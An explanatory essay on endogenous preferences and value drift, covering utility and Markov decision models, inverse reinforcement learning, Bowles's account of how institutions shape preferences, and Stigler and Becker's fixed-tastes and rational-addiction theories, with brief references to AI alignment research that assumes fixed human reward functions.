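# Endogenous Preferences and Value Drift: What Happens to Models That Assume Fixed Objectives

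## Preferences, objectives and the assumption that they stay fixed

A preference is a ranking of one option above another that, together with an agent's beliefs, explains what the agent chooses. An agent is anything that chooses among options, such as a shopper, a firm or a piece of software. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists use preferences to model agents, and in most of these models the preferences come from outside the model and never change. In other models, preferences are endogenous, which means that variables inside the model determine them, such as the agent's own past choices, the institutions it lives under or the other agents it deals with. Value drift is a related kind of change, which builds up over time in what an agent most basically wants, without the agent having aimed at it.

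Both ideas are departures from a standard picture in which an agent has one objective and keeps it, so the standard picture comes first.

### Preference, utility and expected utility

Decision theorists write A ≻ B when an agent strictly prefers A to B, and A ~ B when the agent is indifferent. They usually require preferences to be complete, which means that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. They also require transitivity, which means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. If preferences meet both conditions, a utility function u can usually represent them by assigning each option a number, with u(A) greater than u(B) exactly when the agent prefers A to B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes exceptions in its entry on preferences. Suppose a person ranks jobs by safety and uses pay only to break ties. If safety and pay both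 vary continuously, no utility function can represent that ranking.

Utility in this sense is a way to record rankings, whereas in the older sense it was an amount of pleasure. If only the ranking matters, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 are equivalent to 300, 7 and 1.

Choice under uncertainty depends on how strongly a person prefers some outcomes to others, as well as on the order in which she ranks them. Suppose a traveller must book a week at the coast or a week in the mountains. A sunny week at the coast has utility 10 for her, a rainy week at the coast has utility 0, and a week in the mountains has utility 6 whatever the weather. She thinks the probability of sun at the coast is 0.7. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities it might lead to, each weighted by its probability. The coast has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 and the mountains have 6, so she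 books the coast.

The 6 means that she would be indifferent between the mountains and a gamble with a 60 percent chance of the sunny coast and a 40 percent chance of the rainy one. Frank Ramsey, in an essay written in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in 1944, used choices among gambles in this way to measure how far apart an agent's options lie. Only the relative spacing of the numbers matters, as with temperature scales, so doubling all three and adding five would not change any of her choices.

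### Objectives over time

Most decisions come in sequences, where an action now affects which options are open later. The usual model for this is the Markov decision process, which economists and machine-learning researchers share. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it by the following parts:

- a set of states s, each describing the situation the agent may be in;
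- a set of actions a;
- a transition rule p(s′|s,a), giving the probability that state s′ comes next if the agent takes action a in state s;
- a reward function r(s,a), which scores each action in each state;
- a discount factor β between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards that arrive later.

Here, a policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. The agent seeks the policy that maximizes the expected value of r(s₀,a₀) + βr(s₁,a₁) + β²r(s₂,a₂) + …. With β = 0.9, an action that yields a reward of 3 in every period is worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + … = 30, so it beats an action that yields 20 at once and nothing afterwards. With β = 0.8, the steady rewards are worth only 15, and the agent should take the 20.

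Nobody has to compare infinitely long plans one by one to solve such a problem. If V(s) is the best total the agent can expect from state s, then V satisfies Bellman's equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + β Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

In words, the value of a state is the highest achievable sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. An algorithm can start from any guess at V and repeatedly apply the right-hand side of the equation to converge to the unique solution. Reinforcement learning methods approximate this solution by trial and error. In chess, the reward can be simply 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and programs that play against themselves with that reward have surpassed the best human players.

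The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising expected cumulative reward, a claim known as the reward hypothesis. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out the conditions that goals must meet for the claim to hold. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that these conditions exclude goals that an agent cannot compare with each other, and any goal that no amount of another could outweigh. Some human aims may therefore be impossible to express as a reward function, even if they never change.

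### Reading objectives off behaviour

An observer can rarely see an agent's utility or reward function, so economists have traditionally inferred preferences from observed choices, an approach called revealed preference. In its simplest form, if an agent picks X from a set that also contains Y, the observer records X as at least as good as Y. This yields a usable ranking only if the choices are consistent. The standard test, the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference, requires that an agent who chooses X when Y is available never chooses Y and leaves X from another set containing both.

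Sensible people can fail this test. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dinner guest politely declines the last apple in the bowl. If the bowl had also held an orange, she would have taken the apple. Her choices appear to rank having no fruit both above and below having an apple. The conflict disappears once the observer describes her options as she sees them, because to her, taking the last piece of fruit is a different act from taking one of two.

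Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same idea to sequences of actions by inferring a reward function from an agent's behaviour. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the problem its first formal treatment in machine learning. A typical method starts from a record of the states an agent passed through and the actions it took. The algorithm picks a candidate reward function, computes how an agent maximising it would behave, and adjusts the function to bring that behaviour closer to the record.

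Real behaviour is noisy, so modern methods predict probabilities. Rawat and Rust show that economists and machine-learning researchers arrived separately at nearly the same formula, in which the probability of taking action a in state s is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/σ). Q(s,a) is the reward now plus the discounted value of what follows, and σ sets the amount of noise. If σ is 1 and one of two routes has a Q higher by 1, a driver takes that route about 73 percent of the time. Economists explain the noise by assuming that the driver always takes the best route, but partly for reasons the observer cannot see. Machine-learning researchers instead derive the formula by adding a bonus for randomness to the reward.

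Even if an agent's preferences never change, an observer cannot infer a unique reward function from its behaviour, because many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. In the extreme case, a function that assigns zero reward to everything makes all behaviour equally good. Researchers have to add restrictions, such as fixing the reward of one action in each state in advance. The inference is even harder when preferences change during observation.

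### Derived and fundamental change

The standard picture can easily account for some changes of preference. Suppose someone offers you one of two lottery tickets, and you have no reason to favour either. Then you learn that the left-hand ticket has the winning number. You now strongly prefer that ticket, but your wish to win has not changed.

The preference for the left-hand ticket is a derived preference because it follows from a preference for winning over losing and a belief that this ticket wins. A fundamental preference doesn't depend on any other preference of the agent. A derived preference can change because a belief changes or because an underlying preference changes. Fundamental change means a change in fundamental preferences.

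The traveller can switch from the coast to the mountains in either way. If a worse forecast lowers her estimate of sun to 0.5, the coast's expected utility falls to 5 and the mountains win with their old score of 6. Nothing has happened to her tastes. Alternatively, she may come to love walking, so that a week in the mountains rises from 6 to 12, above even a sunny week at the coast. In that case the forecast is irrelevant. (The claim that every apparent change of the second kind is really one of the first has had influential defenders in economics.)

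A change in preference is derived only when new information causes it by altering what the agent believes an option will bring. Information can also change preferences in other ways. News of a death, for example, may leave a sociable person with no taste for company without changing her beliefs about what company would bring. Knowing that new information set off a change is therefore not enough to classify it as derived.

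Perhaps no preference is fundamental in this sense, since even a preference for chocolate over strawberry could depend on beliefs about what is in them. The usual reply is that justification has to stop somewhere, because a finite mind cannot hold an endless series of preferences, each justified by the next, and a series that loops back on itself justifies nothing. People do stop, often quickly, at "I just like it more".

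### Mental state or summary of choices

What it means for a preference to change depends on what a preference is. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, set out the two main positions. Behaviourists treat preferences and beliefs as constructs that re-describe what people do. Mentalists treat them as real features of the mind, which science may infer without observing, as physicists do with electrons. Dietrich and List defend mentalism as the better fit with scientific practice.

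The behavioural reading still has defenders. Critics object that an observer cannot interpret choices without some appeal to the chooser's beliefs. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, replies that this establishes only a limited mentalism, in which the chooser's mental states help determine how to describe the options. In the dinner example, the observer has to know that the guest sees the apple as the last one, but can still treat her preference as a pattern in her choices.

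When preferences are fixed, the two readings seldom lead to different models, but they treat the traveller's switch to the mountains differently. On the mental reading, there is a fact about whether her beliefs or her tastes changed, and one can look for a cause, such as a persuasive friend or a good first trip. On the behavioural reading, only further choices can distinguish a change in beliefs from a change in tastes. For example, if she is offered a coast with guaranteed sun, she will take it if the forecast was behind the switch and refuse it if she now loves walking. If no such choice is available, the behavioural reading implies that there is no fact about which one changed.

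The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts machines among agents that have no mental states but may still behave as if they ranked options and chose accordingly. For such agents, "preferences" can only mean preferences reconstructed from behaviour. In this sense, a researcher can report that a program's objective has shifted, meaning that a different reward function now best explains its behaviour, without deciding whether the program has a mind.

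### The fixed-objective assumption

The assumption of fixed preferences is that one function ranks the agent's options at every time, and nothing in the model changes that function. The notation for a Markov decision process reflects this assumption, since the state and action have time subscripts but the reward function r does not.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) relaxes the assumption that preferences stay fixed. It uses θ for a person's cognitive state, which includes preferences and anything else, such as beliefs or emotions, that affects how the person evaluates an action. Each θ has its own reward function, and the transition rule determines both the next θ and the next state of the world, so an action may change both. An ordinary Markov decision process is the special case with only one θ. If θ stands for preferences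 alone, the fixed-objective assumption means that θ never changes, whatever anyone does.

This is compatible with behaviour that changes a good deal. A person who eats when hungry and stops when full may be following one reward function throughout, with hunger as part of the state. Carroll and colleagues point out that treating all preference change this way, by making θ one more component of the state, does not settle which θ to use for the evaluation. If the traveller scores the mountains at 6 before she goes and 12 once she is there, a modeller can write both numbers into one large function, but has then decided, perhaps without noticing, which score counts at which moment.

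The assumption that preferences stay fixed is widespread in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want. Carroll and colleagues find that existing techniques model human preferences with a single static reward function. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, say that much AI research treats preferences as stable, stored inside the person and merely revealed by choice. They grant that this makes formal modelling possible, but think decades of evidence from psychology and economics count against it as a description of people. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind build their models in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* on the premise that values are neither fixed nor universal.

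### What the assumption makes possible

Researchers have kept the assumption partly because so much depends on it, most clearly prediction. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied so little that researchers could hardly learn from past data what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues, in work that Rawat and Rust describe, estimated what Danish consumers wanted from cars under the high tax and then computed how they would buy and trade cars under other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise total revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. The calculation assumes that preferences stay the same when taxes change, so it would leave out any stronger taste for driving that cheaper new cars gave people.

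The Danish result also includes a judgment that most citizens are better off. That judgment needs a standard that applies both before and after the reform, and a fixed utility function supplies one. In the terms of Carroll and colleagues, a problem with a single reward function is never normatively ambiguous, because at least one policy is best by that function. But even when preferences stay fixed, a function that predicts people's choices well may be a poor measure of their welfare because, as the economist Amartya Sen argued, people also choose out of habit, principle or commitment to others.

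Planning also relies on the assumption that preferences stay fixed. V can appear on both sides of Bellman's equation because the agent who reaches state s′ will rank actions by the same reward function r as the agent planning now. A plan that is best today is therefore still best when the agent carries it out. If the later agent had a different reward function, the planner would have to predict its choices much as one predicts another person's.

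Assuming that preferences stay fixed helps learning because observations from different times are all evidence about the same preferences, so more data improves the estimate. The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters, which describes how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery. Recommendations based on it improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

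Pooling of this kind is harder to justify for moral judgements. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) observes that AI alignment applications often rely on a static snapshot of a person's preferences, which may come from a single session. If the same person answers the same question differently a month later, a learner that assumes a fixed objective cannot represent a change of mind and must count the difference as error.

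## How endogenous preferences differ from unstable ones

Models with fixed objectives assume that preferences come from outside the model and that they do not change. Either assumption can be false while the other is true.

### Where a preference comes from and whether it lasts

An endogenous preference has its cause inside the model. An unstable one does not persist over time or across situations, whatever its cause. The two properties can combine in four ways:

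| | Lasts | Does not last |
|---|---|---|
| Cause inside the model | a liking for chilli that began in childhood | a craving that grows with each cigarette |
| Cause outside the model | the textbook consumer's taste for apples over pears | a low mood that makes staying in more attractive than seeing friends |

A preference is endogenous if something inside the model causes it, whether or not it later changes. A child whose family and friends eat chilli usually comes to like it, and may still like it at eighty. A smoker's craving is also endogenous, because her past smoking causes it, but her preferences are unstable. At sixteen she would rather not smoke, and at twenty she ranks a cigarette above breakfast. (One economic theory explains even this change with a deeper taste that stays the same.) Preferences can also be unstable without being endogenous. For example, a grey week in February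 might lower someone's mood and change what she wants, but a model of her social life would leave out the weather. The textbook consumer's preferences are neither endogenous nor unstable, because she starts with a ranking the model doesn't explain and keeps it.

An endogenous cause is inside the model, but it may be outside the person. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) models many people in a shared environment, so it treats a person's society, culture and physical surroundings as endogenous causes. The same preference can therefore be exogenous in one model and endogenous in another, even if the person hasn't changed. A model of one week's grocery shopping treats a person's liking for chilli as exogenous, whereas a model of family life may explain it.

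Jacobs (2016), in *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, argues that whether preferences are stable is, strictly speaking, a matter of definition. In one example, someone chooses differently between ice cream and winter boots in January and July, although prices and her income are the same. An economist can conclude that her preferences changed, or add the season to her utility function and conclude that they stayed the same. But once a modeller has chosen a description and a time span, it is a factual question whether the ranking persists, for example whether she wants ice cream again next July.

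Behaviour can differ depending on why preferences change. *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (2026) compares two kinds of model in which an agent's hidden preferences evolve. In the older kind, they evolve by themselves, and an analyst uses the observable record to estimate how likely each possible preference is. In the new model, those probabilities also affect what the agent enjoys now and what it will want next. This generates patterns of choice that no model with exogenous change can reproduce.

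### Why economists often merge the two ideas

Standard theory is partly responsible for the confusion between endogenous and unstable preferences. As Jacobs notes, it assumes that preferences are both exogenous and stable, so critics tend to reject both assumptions at once. Daniel Zizzo's encyclopedia entry *Endogenous Preferences* defines preferences as endogenous when other factors determine and may change them. Some writers on welfare economics go further and use "endogenous" to mean unstable and dependent on context.

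Bronk and Beckert (2022) connect endogeneity to instability in *The Instability of Preferences*. They argue that advertising, new products and shared stories about the future partly construct what people want from markets, and that preferences keep changing because these influences do. The changes are far from random, because a striking event or a clever campaign for "ethical" goods can move many people in the same direction. This argument is plausible for fashions and brands, but it depends on causes that keep changing. A preference can be very stable if its cause stays constant, or acts once and has a lasting effect.

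In *Endogenous Preferences* (1998), the economist Samuel Bowles makes persistence a condition for something to be a preference at all. He holds that preferences can explain behaviour only if they persist over time and carry over to new situations.

This gives a test for whether an institution has changed people's preferences or only their incentives. Suppose a firm fines its clerks for lateness and one starts arriving on time. If she is still late to meet her friends, the fine explains her behaviour. If she becomes punctual with friends too, and stays punctual after she leaves the firm, she has probably acquired a preference for punctuality. Bowles compares this to acquiring an accent, which people pick up from those around them, mostly without meaning to, and take with them when they move.

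### Bowles's five channels

Bowles identified five channels through which markets, firms and other economic institutions may affect preferences.

People make different choices from the same options depending on whether the setting looks like a market. Much of the evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the split. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues found that proposers offered less when they had earned their role in a trivia quiz and the instructions called the game an exchange. Carpenter (2005), in *Endogenous Social Preferences*, objects that a selfish proposer would also offer less if she thought the market setting made rejection less likely, so her preferences need not have changed. But Hoffman's team also saw smaller offers in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot reject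 the split, so the objection does not apply there. Still, Bowles thinks the market setting brings out selfish behaviour that people already had in their repertoire. If the setting had formed a new preference, people would keep making the same choice after it was removed, and he knew of no evidence that they do.

Carpenter tried to measure the preferences themselves. Participants made 24 choices about dividing money with a stranger, played a bargaining or similar game, then made eight more choices. A control group skipped the game. Carpenter found that market competition made people less generous, even in choices outside the game. However, the second measurement came in the same session, so it can't show that the effect lasts.

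A reward can make people like an activity less for its own sake. William Upton ran a field experiment in Kansas City and Denver in which he offered money to some of 1,261 prospective blood donors. Among people with a record of donating, those offered money were substantially less likely to give. Bowles adds that close supervision and threats of punishment seem to have similar effects, so the effect does not appear to be specific to money or markets.

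**Norms.** Institutions influence who deals with whom and how often, and therefore which traits pay. A reputation for honesty is worth little among strangers who will never meet again. Bowles models this with a population in which a share p has trait x, say trustworthiness, and everyone else has trait y, opportunism. People copy traits partly because they pay and partly because they are common. The mix stops changing when

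ασ(p − k)/(1 − α) = b_y(p) − b_x(p)

Here α is the weight of conformity relative to payoffs, σ is the strength of the pull towards the common trait, and k is the share at which that pull is zero. The payoffs to the two traits are b_x and b_y. Suppose α = 0.5, σ = 1 and k = 0.5, and opportunists earn 2p − 1.2 more than trustworthy people, so that cheating pays best when most people are honest. The solution is p = 0.7, so conformity keeps 70 percent of people trustworthy even though opportunists earn 0.2 more. If anonymous trade then adds 0.1 to the gain from opportunism at every p, the trustworthy share falls to 60 percent. In both cases the population returns to its equilibrium after a small disturbance. Its preferences are endogenous, but the mix of traits is stable as long as the institutions do not change.

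People generalise from what works in their jobs to the rest of their lives. Melvin Kohn and colleagues surveyed male employees in Japan, Poland and the United States, and found that men who directed their own work also valued self-direction in their leisure and in their children. Data that followed workers over time suggested that self-directed work makes people more independent, and that independent people also choose such work. Robert Karasek followed Swedish workers from 1968 to 1974, when many firms were redesigning jobs. Workers whose jobs became more passive also became more passive in their leisure and in politics. Bowles's test requires this kind of carry-over to life outside work, although workers were not randomly assigned to the new jobs.

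**Cultural transmission.** Economic life affects how adults raise and teach children. In a comparison of 79 mostly non-literate societies, Herbert Barry, Irvin Child and Margaret Bacon could predict with considerable accuracy from a society's economy whether adults pressed children towards compliance or assertion. Hunter-gatherers stressed independence, while more stratified farming societies stressed obedience. This comparison cannot rule out that something else shaped both the economy and the parenting.

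Bowles conceded that little of this evidence would convince a confirmed sceptic. Since then, researchers have run randomised field experiments that follow people for years.

### Experiments on lasting change

*The Formation of Prosociality* (Kosse, Deckers and colleagues, 2018) studied 590 families in Bonn and Cologne with children in the first years of primary school. Each family had a low income, parents without a university-entrance qualification, or a single parent. The researchers picked 212 families at random and offered each child a volunteer mentor for a year. About three quarters of these children got one, and they spent an average of 92 hours with their mentors, visiting museums, cooking or talking.

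The researchers measured prosociality by having children divide tokens, exchangeable for toys, between themselves and children they did not know. They combined the results with the children's answers about trusting others and the mothers' reports of how considerate their children were. After the year, children in the mentoring group scored 27 percent of a standard deviation above the control group, enough to move a child from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. Two years later the gap was still 22 percent of a standard deviation.

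The effect lasted and extended to anonymous children who had nothing to do with the mentor, so it does well on Bowles's test. But the measure covers more than preferences, because trust is a belief about other people. Mothers also knew whether their child had a mentor. The sharing game comes closest to measuring a preference, and sharing rose after the year. All the families had volunteered, so others might respond differently. The difference between the groups lasted, but the experiment does not show that any child's preferences stayed fixed. Over the two years after the programme, average prosociality rose by 44 percent of a standard deviation across all groups, including children without mentors.

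In the Indian state of Haryana, a human rights organisation called Breakthrough ran classroom discussions about gender equality for two and a half years. The programme, randomly assigned by school, reached pupils in grades 7 to 10 at 150 government schools (Jayachandran, 2019). Dhar, Jain and Jayachandran (2022), in *Reshaping Adolescents' Gender Attitudes*, found that it made attitudes more supportive of gender equality by 0.18 standard deviations, which is equivalent to converting 16 percent of regressive attitudes. The effect was still there two years after the programme ended.

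Pupils may have learnt which answers adults wanted to hear, so changes in behaviour matter here. Dhar and colleagues found that pupils, especially boys, reported behaving more equally, but found only weak evidence of an effect on two measures based on actual choices. *Reshaping gender attitudes in India through schools*, an eight-year follow-up, found a smaller effect on attitudes when participants were about 20. The women reported more personal autonomy but had not stayed in education longer, worked more or married later. Their preferences may have changed while their families or the job market limited what they could do about it, or the programme may have changed what they say more than what they want. The trial cannot separate these explanations.

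Ashraf, Bau and colleagues (2025), in *Ten Years of Relational Power*, studied a programme that taught negotiation skills to adolescent girls in Lusaka, Zambia. They found that, ten years later, it had led participants to complete 0.27 more years of education, marry later and express less traditional gender attitudes. But the extra schooling or later marriages may have caused the change in attitudes, so the study does not isolate a direct effect of the training on what the women value.

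Some preferences may be open to influence only at certain ages. In *The Right Timing Matters*, a randomised trial with more than 3,200 participants, Breitkopf, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) gave the same programme to Bangladeshi children in grades 2 to 5. Patience and self-control were most malleable at ages 7 to 8, while prosociality was about equally malleable from 7 to 11. Not every programme works, though. *Toward an Understanding of the Development of Time Preferences*, a field experiment with over 1,200 children aged 3 to 12, found that older children were more patient, but no significant link between patience and assignment to an early schooling programme.

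### What counts as value drift

Value drift is cumulative change in an agent's fundamental preferences that the agent did not intend, and it is not necessarily bad. Suppose a lawyer takes a well-paid job to clear a debt, and each year she gives money 3 percent more weight relative to free time. After twenty years the weight has risen by about 80 percent, although her preferences would have looked stable from one year to the next. If the model includes the work and colleagues that caused the drift, the drift is endogenous. Drift can also come from outside a model. Kanwal and Tran note that people tend to care more about emotional stability and meaningful relationships as they age, and few models of choice include ageing.

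Learning a fact is not drift when it changes only derived preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) separates this kind of learning from "genuine value change", where the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones. People may not know which has happened to them. Jacobs suggests that someone who likes to think of herself as consistent may blame changed circumstances for what was really a change of taste.

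Random fluctuation in preferences can produce drift if its effects persist, but not if they cancel out. Which happens depends on the generating process, the rule by which present preferences and experience produce the next preferences. Suppose a person's weight on money, θ, has a fixed centre, and each month a fresh shock of typical size 1 moves it up or down from there. Two measurements will then typically differ by about 1.4, whether they are a month or a decade apart. If each shock instead carries over, so that θ at time t + 1 equals θ at time t plus the new shock, then after 100 months θ will typically be about 10 away from where it began.

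Sensitivity to context is more systematic. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) points out that the preferences people express change in regular ways with how options are presented. In anchoring experiments, even an irrelevant number can change what people will pay. But if restoring the old presentation brings back the old ranking, the change in presentation had no lasting effect on preferences.

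People can also change their preferences on purpose. Bowles mentions people who learn to appreciate classical music because they notice that its devotees enjoy it. This isn't drift, because they intended the change. He thinks people acquire most preferences without choosing them this way. Choosing an action is also different from choosing its effect on one's preferences. The lawyer, for example, chose her job without choosing to care more about money. Kanwal and Tran describe evidence that people who pick one option often come to value it more and the rejected option less, mainly if their initial preferences were weak or uncertain.

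### Hunger, a pill and a conversion

A person prefers a sandwich to a book when she is hungry and the book once she has eaten, so her ranking reverses several times a day. Carroll and colleagues summarise work by economists who list satiation and bodily urges among the sources of preference change. On this description, her preference is unstable, and it is endogenous if the model includes her meals. If the model instead treats hunger as part of the state, her preferences may not change at all. The reversal is not value drift under either description, because each meal brings her back to roughly where she started.

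A pill that makes someone like broccoli is harder to classify. If it makes broccoli taste sweet, she may have liked sweet things all along, and only a derived preference has changed. If the flavour stays the same and she now wants what she used to dislike, the classification depends on how the change happened. If she took the pill for that purpose, she chose the change, so it isn't drift. If someone slipped it into her coffee, she didn't choose the change, but it still isn't drift because it happened all at once rather than cumulatively. It would be drift if her taste changed gradually over months as a side effect of a daily headache pill. In each case the new preference may last for life, so how a preference arose does not determine whether it is stable.

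Suppose a woman joins a choir for the music, makes friends in the congregation and after some years is devout. She is glad of it and would not go back. If her devotion does not simply follow from new beliefs, this is value drift, because a fundamental preference changed gradually without her aiming at it. It is drift even though she endorses it, because her endorsement comes from the preferences she has now, not those she had when she joined. It would not be drift if she had joined in order to become a believer, or if an argument had convinced her that God exists and she had become devout because she already wished to live rightly. Her old friends might still see drift in those cases. A comment on the forum post *against value drift* observes that people who still hold someone's former views may mistake even a change that came from research or introspection for drift. Whether her present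 approval makes the change legitimate is a separate question, on which philosophers disagree.

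## Can every change of taste be explained by fixed deeper tastes?

A girl who would rather not smoke at sixteen and ranks a cigarette above breakfast at twenty seems to have changed her tastes. Two economists at the University of Chicago thought there was a better way to describe her. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and much the same in everyone, and look elsewhere for the causes of changed behaviour. (The title is a Latin saying, that there is no disputing about tastes.)

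Their case rests on three premises:

- Economists can redescribe apparent changes of taste as changes in prices, incomes, information or skills.
- The redescription predicts behaviour at least as well.
- It avoids ad hoc explanations, since "her tastes changed" fits any behaviour whatever.

Stigler and Becker admitted that nobody could prove their thesis directly. They tried to show that it works even for cases that seem especially hard for it to explain, such as addiction, fashion and advertising.

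### How the redescription works

In Stigler and Becker's theory, people combine the goods they buy with time and skill to produce the things they want for their own sake, which the theory calls commodities. Someone who listens to Bach is producing musical enjoyment. Suppose a novice gets one unit of it from an hour's listening, and two after some years of practice. Each unit now takes her half an hour instead of an hour, so she consumes more of it, just as she would buy more apples if they became cheaper. Her taste for musical enjoyment, relative to other things, hasn't changed.

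Heroin has the opposite effect on skill. The commodity is euphoria, and each dose reduces the user's capacity to feel it later. Suppose a dose gives ten units of euphoria at first but only five after a year, so each unit takes twice as much heroin. If the user cuts back only from ten units to eight, she needs 1.6 doses instead of one. Her heroin use has risen by 60 percent and her euphoria has fallen by 20 percent, but her tastes are the same. If she had cut back to four units, she would have needed only 0.8 of a dose, and her use would have fallen. Stigler and Becker therefore think heroin use grows because demand for euphoria was insensitive to price in the first place, which reverses the usual account that addiction makes people insensitive to price.

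With fashion, the commodity is social distinction, which people gain by adopting early what others will soon approve of. A new style of coat may provide it for one winter, until everyone has one. Someone who wants the same distinction every year has to keep buying new styles. She may have to spend more each year, because distinction is largely relative and hers falls when her neighbours dress better.

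On this view, advertising changes people's beliefs, true or false, about what a product will do for them. If an advertisement convinces a man that a watch will impress his colleagues, prestige seems cheaper to him than before, but his taste for it hasn't changed.

### What it predicts

Stories like these are easy to construct, so a lot depends on the second premise. Stigler and Becker do draw predictions from them. A tax should barely reduce addicts' use of a harmfully addictive good, but substantially reduce their use of a beneficial one. Fashions should appear in visible goods that wear out fairly soon, such as clothes, but not in car pistons. After a lasting change in society, old people should change their ways less than the young, because they have fewer years to benefit from new skills.

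The prediction about age is the most interesting, since the common explanation is that young people are more easily drawn to novelty. The prediction about pistons is weaker evidence, because anyone who thinks people come to like what they see others wearing would expect the same. The editor of the *American Economic Review*, which published the paper, had complained to Stigler and Becker that the sections on addiction, habits and fads didn't seem to yield refutable hypotheses.

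### Rational addiction

Eleven years later there was a more testable theory. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, dropped euphoria and let a person's utility at each moment depend directly on her past consumption:

u(y, c, S)

Here c is present consumption of the addictive good, y is consumption of everything else, and S is a stock that past consumption has built up. In the simplest version the stock changes at the rate

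dS/dt = c − δS

so use adds to the stock and a share δ of it decays in each period. Suppose a smoker gets through 100 packs a year and loses a quarter of her stock each year. In yearly steps, the stock levels off at 400, and if she then quits it falls to 300 after one year and 225 after two. (For some parameter values, consumption keeps growing instead of settling down.)

Past smoking makes a person worse off at any given level of current smoking, which is called tolerance, but raises the benefit of one more cigarette, which is called reinforcement. Suppose an evening is worth 10 to someone who has never smoked, and 11 with a cigarette. To a heavy smoker, the same evening is worth 4 without a cigarette and 9 with one. The smoker is worse off either way, but a cigarette adds 5 to her evening and only 1 to the nonsmoker's. A single unchanging function of current smoking, c, and the stock of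 past smoking, S, yields all four numbers.

Someone who looks ahead also counts the harm that a larger stock will do to her later utility and earnings. Becker and Murphy add the value of this harm to the shop price to get the full price of a cigarette. Past use raises the full price too, because the harm mounts as the stock grows. Present smoking therefore raises future smoking only if the extra pull outweighs the extra cost, which in their model means that

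(σ + 2δ)α_cS > −α_SS

Here σ is the rate at which the person discounts the future, α_cS is how much the stock raises the pull of another cigarette, and −α_SS is how fast the harm from each further unit of stock rises as the stock grows. Take δ = 0.2, α_cS = 1 and α_SS = −0.5. For a patient person with σ = 0.05, the left side is 0.45 and the right side is 0.5, so she doesn't become addicted. For an impatient person with σ = 0.2, the left side is 0.6, so she may become addicted.

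Becker and Murphy's 1988 model abandons part of the original thesis by using differences in patience to help explain who becomes addicted. In 1977 Stigler and Becker had claimed that no assumption of different tastes had ever illuminated any significant behaviour, and that their approach, applied consistently, would rule out discounting the future. Becker and Murphy suggest that old people may act impatiently simply because they have few years left, but that can't explain a difference between two people of the same age. Experimental evidence also counts against the idea that everyone has the same tastes. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum: An Experimental Investigation* (2014), which used Stigler and Becker's framework, measured risk-taking, competitiveness and confidence, and found considerable differences between people.

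The model is testable because it predicts how people respond to expected prices. Suppose a government announces that a heavy cigarette tax will start next January. A smoker who ignores the future carries on as before, but a rational addict cuts down now, because what she smokes this year will strengthen her craving next year, when cigarettes will cost more.

### Cigarettes and milk

Becker and Murphy thought smokers clearly looked ahead. They cite an estimate that, eleven years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and health, cigarette consumption per person was 34 percent lower than it would have been without the new information. Smoking among men aged 21 to 24 fell by more than a third, although the worst health effects were decades away for them. But smoking would also be expected to fall if it had become less respectable, so the fall doesn't show that concern about the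 distant future was the cause.

Price data allow a closer test. In *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994) found that people smoked more when past or future prices were lower, and that smoking responded almost twice as much to a price change in the long run as in the short run, as one would expect if the stock of past smoking takes time to adjust.

The standard test for rational addiction regresses this year's consumption on this year's price and on consumption last year and next year. If the coefficient on next year's consumption is positive, economists infer that people were looking ahead. Auld and Grootendorst (2004) applied the test to Canadian data on milk, eggs and oranges, and all three appeared rationally addictive. Milk even appeared more addictive than cigarettes. The likely reason is that a country's consumption of most things changes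 slowly, so each year's consumption is close to that of the years before and after, and the coefficient can be positive even if nobody is looking ahead. Auld and Grootendorst confirmed with simulated data that false positives were likely in such cases.

Dragone and Raggi (2020), in *Solving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, replaced next year's consumption with next year's price, because people with only a habit have no reason to respond to a price they haven't yet faced. On the same Canadian data, people smoked less ahead of a price rise, with a coefficient on next year's price of −0.14 and a standard error of 0.015. For the three foods, the coefficient could not be distinguished from zero, but the milk estimate, 0.285 with a standard error of 0.169, is too imprecise to rule out an effect.

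Even a perfect result here would be better evidence for foresight than for fixed tastes. A smoker who expected cigarettes to change her tastes, and wanted to avoid an expensive craving, would also cut down before a tax rise. Dragone and Raggi also acknowledge that the test can't distinguish addicts who keep postponing their plans to quit next month from Becker and Murphy's addicts, who carry out their plans.

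That distinction matters for how one treats addicts. Becker and Murphy accept that many addicts are miserable, often because a divorce or a death led them to start, but claim they would be more miserable if someone stopped them. This is plausible if the addict's behaviour follows a consistent plan, but much less so if the addict wants to quit and keeps failing.

### Are fixed tastes any less ad hoc?

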